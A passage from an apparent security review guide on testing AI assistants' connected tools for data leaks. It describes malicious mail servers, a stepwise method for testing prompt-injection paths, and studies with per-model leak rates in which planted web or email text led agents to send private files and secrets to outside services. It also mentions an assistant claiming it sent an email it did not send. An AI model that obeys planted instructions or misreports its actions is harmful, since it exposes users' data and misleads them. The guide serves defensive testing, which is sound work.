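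Hou and colleagues assume that the server's developer is honest, but the developer of the malicious server that posed as Postmark's in 2025 was not. A mail action can deliver the user's message as requested and also send a hidden copy to the developer. Every normal email then leaks, without any planted instruction. The action's name, description and parameters can be identical to those of an honest action.

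If an email tool secretly sends a copy of each message to someone else, a reviewer who sends a test message to a colleague will still see it arrive as expected. To detect the copy, the reviewer must read the code or compare the recipients in the mail service's delivery log with those in the call. If the server runs on the developer's own machines, even these checks may miss it, because the developer can copy the message before passing it to the mail service. The reviewer should therefore treat the operator of a remote server as a recipient of everything sent to it.

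Watching the network helps with servers that run locally, because it can reveal traffic that an action's results don't show. In a test on 30 small programs with known behaviour, Tan and colleagues' scanner found 16 of 18 planted problems. The two it missed were in programs built to contact an attacker's server without leaving usable evidence in their output, so a tester who looks only at an action's results would miss them too.

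### Testing a suspected path safely

A reviewer can test a path without exposing customers' data or putting attack text where other people's assistants might read it. Suppose the sales team wants to test its most serious path, which runs from a support ticket through the shared drive to an outside email address.

1. **Set up test accounts.** The team makes a copy of the assistant with its own ticket system, drive and mailbox. No real access key should work there.
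2. **Plant marked dummy data.** Each place gets a different random string, so that the tester can tell which one leaked. Tan and colleagues used separate markers for files, settings and the values sent to an action.
3. **Use a receiver that the tester owns.** This could be a mailbox or a web server. Network rules should block every other outside address, in case the model picks the wrong one.
4. **Test each link by itself.** The tester puts a harmless marker in a ticket and checks whether `get_ticket` returns it. They then ask the assistant openly to read the dummy file, and to email it to the receiver. If all three work, the path exists mechanically.
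5. **Test the model's response last.** The tester adds a planted instruction and gives the assistant an ordinary request, such as handling the ticket.
6. **Check the receiver and the network log.** The chat window may look normal after a leak. It may also contain a claim that the assistant sent an email when it didn't.
7. **Clean up.** The tester deletes the markers and cancels the test credentials.

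Zhang and colleagues stored only a harmless marker on services they didn't own. Once their local copy of the MCP server had retrieved the marker, they replaced it with an instruction in the server's memory. The instruction never existed on the outside service, so nobody else could come across it. They also skipped any test that would irreversibly delete data or affect other people's records.

Tan and colleagues saw at least one of their markers in text intended for the model in 12 of 33 projects, but a marker that comes back isn't always a leak. In one project, an action returned a dummy secret from the server's settings, which would be serious if the secret were real. In another, an error message only repeated the value that the testers had sent.

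Data may have leaked even if the marker is missing. The server may have reformatted or summarized the text, so a search for the exact string would fail.

#### How many runs are enough

Models behave differently from one run to the next. If a path leaks with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

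| True leak rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers apply only to the planted text the tester used, and different wording may work more often. A rule enforced in code takes much less work to test, because the tester can send an outside address directly to the part of the application that checks recipients. If the check rejects the address, that result doesn't depend on the model. The tester should repeat the call in each mode of the product, since automatic or scheduled runs may skip the check.

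### What happened when researchers tested whole chains

Zhao and colleagues tested ten chains of popular actions ten times each, including the email campaign described earlier. All ten chains used the same set-up, with Cursor choosing the model and approvals turned off.

| Planted text arrived in | Private data | Where the data went | Leaks in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | Local file | Gmail message | 8 |
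| A web page | Program settings | Notion page | 7 |
| A web page | Spreadsheet | Feishu document | 6 |
| A web page | Slack history | Email campaign | 4 |
| An email | Record of recent calls | Issue in a tracker | 3 |
| An email | Older emails | Outlook message | 3 |
| A web page | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| A web page | Project list | Monday.com item | 2 |
| A web page | Database | Linear issue | 1 |
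| A web page | Work plan | Name of a music collection folder | 0 |

Nine of the ten chains leaked at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs leaked. The planted text reached the model in every run, so whether a run leaked depended on what happened afterwards. Five of the nine chains that leaked ended in a document, an issue or a project record rather than a message. A reviewer who looked only for actions with "send" in the name would have missed them. In these five chains, the attacker must also be able to open the record, which depends on who has access to the workspace.

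The researchers think the last chain failed because its actions had so little to do with one another. Reading a work plan doesn't naturally lead to naming a folder of records. They may be right, but a chain that leaks 10% of the time would produce no leaks in ten runs about 35% of the time, so this result isn't enough evidence for a reviewer to rule the chain out.

### Do resistant models make the review unnecessary?

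The researchers then took the chain from a web page to a local file to Gmail and tried it with different models. They used three versions of the planted text and up to five applications, with five runs for each combination. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Model | Runs with a leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 | 60% |
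| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

A team that uses a model like the last two might reasonably ask why it should trace 80 paths. These models date from 2025, and later ones may resist attacks better. All 720 injection attempts failed in the test of Anthropic's automatic check. Several of the systems described earlier that put protections in code also complete noticeably fewer tasks. If the model would refuse the attack without them, the team may be giving up useful features for very little benefit.

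But the 75 runs used only three fixed texts, and an attacker can rewrite a text that fails. Small changes matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku leaked in one of 25 runs with one version and seven of 25 with another. The 2025 study of adaptive attackers, described earlier, shows that a defence can do very well against fixed attacks and then fail against people who keep trying. It tested published defences rather than this year's models, so its success rates may not apply to them.

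The runs are also too few to rule out a low leak rate. A model that leaked 1% of the time would have a 47% chance of showing no leak in 75 runs. Even 720 runs in a row without a leak are compatible with a rate of about 0.4%. That is close to the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public competition described at the start, and still high enough for an attacker to succeed by making many attempts.

The application affects the result too. Nine of GPT-4.1's 12 leaks happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding application, and none in two of the others. Cursor leaked in nine of 15 runs when it chose the model automatically, but in none of 30 when the researchers selected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that relies on a resistant model has to make sure its application uses that model, even when the model is busy or too expensive.

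Many leaks don't depend on planted instructions. A model that resists such instructions can still email the wrong person when two contacts share a name, or answer a contractor who isn't entitled to the data. It also can't detect that a mail server is secretly copying messages.

If the model resists planted text, the sales team has good reason to move paths that start with such text further down its list, as long as it records the model and the test behind that decision. It shouldn't do the same for paths where data leaks through mistakes, malicious users or a server's code. A resistant model and a short review may be enough for an assistant that can read only a product catalogue, but if the assistant can read access keys, the harm from a single successful attack could far outweigh the effort of the review.

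### Judging when a review is complete

To estimate what a review missed, two people can label the same actions without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first finds 20 outbound fields, the second finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. Together they found 23, so about one is probably missing.

The estimate is probably too low, because two people who read the same definitions tend to overlook the same things. The estimate is better if one person reads the definitions and the other works from code, permissions and test calls.

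A review is complete enough to act on when the reviewer can answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Does every action in the captured requests, the servers' lists and the code appear in the inventory, with an explanation for each difference?
2. Does the inventory include other agents, memory, code execution, and anything the chat window loads?
3. Does every parameter and result field have its labels, or a recorded reason for having none?
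4. Has somebody run each action with dummy data, or written down why they couldn't?
5. Does the record name the servers whose code nobody has read, and treat their operators as recipients?
6. Has the reviewer traced paths across different servers and agents, as well as within each one?
7. Has the reviewer also checked for leaks through mistakes and through users with few rights?
8. For each high-ranking path, does the record separate evidence that the path works from evidence about the model's behaviour?
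9. Do the test results include the model, application, mode, date and number of runs?
10. After each fix, did somebody repeat the test and confirm that code outside the model blocks the leak?
11. Does every path that remains open have an owner who accepted the risk, and a review date?
12. Has the company saved the definitions, and does somebody have the job of reopening the review when they change?
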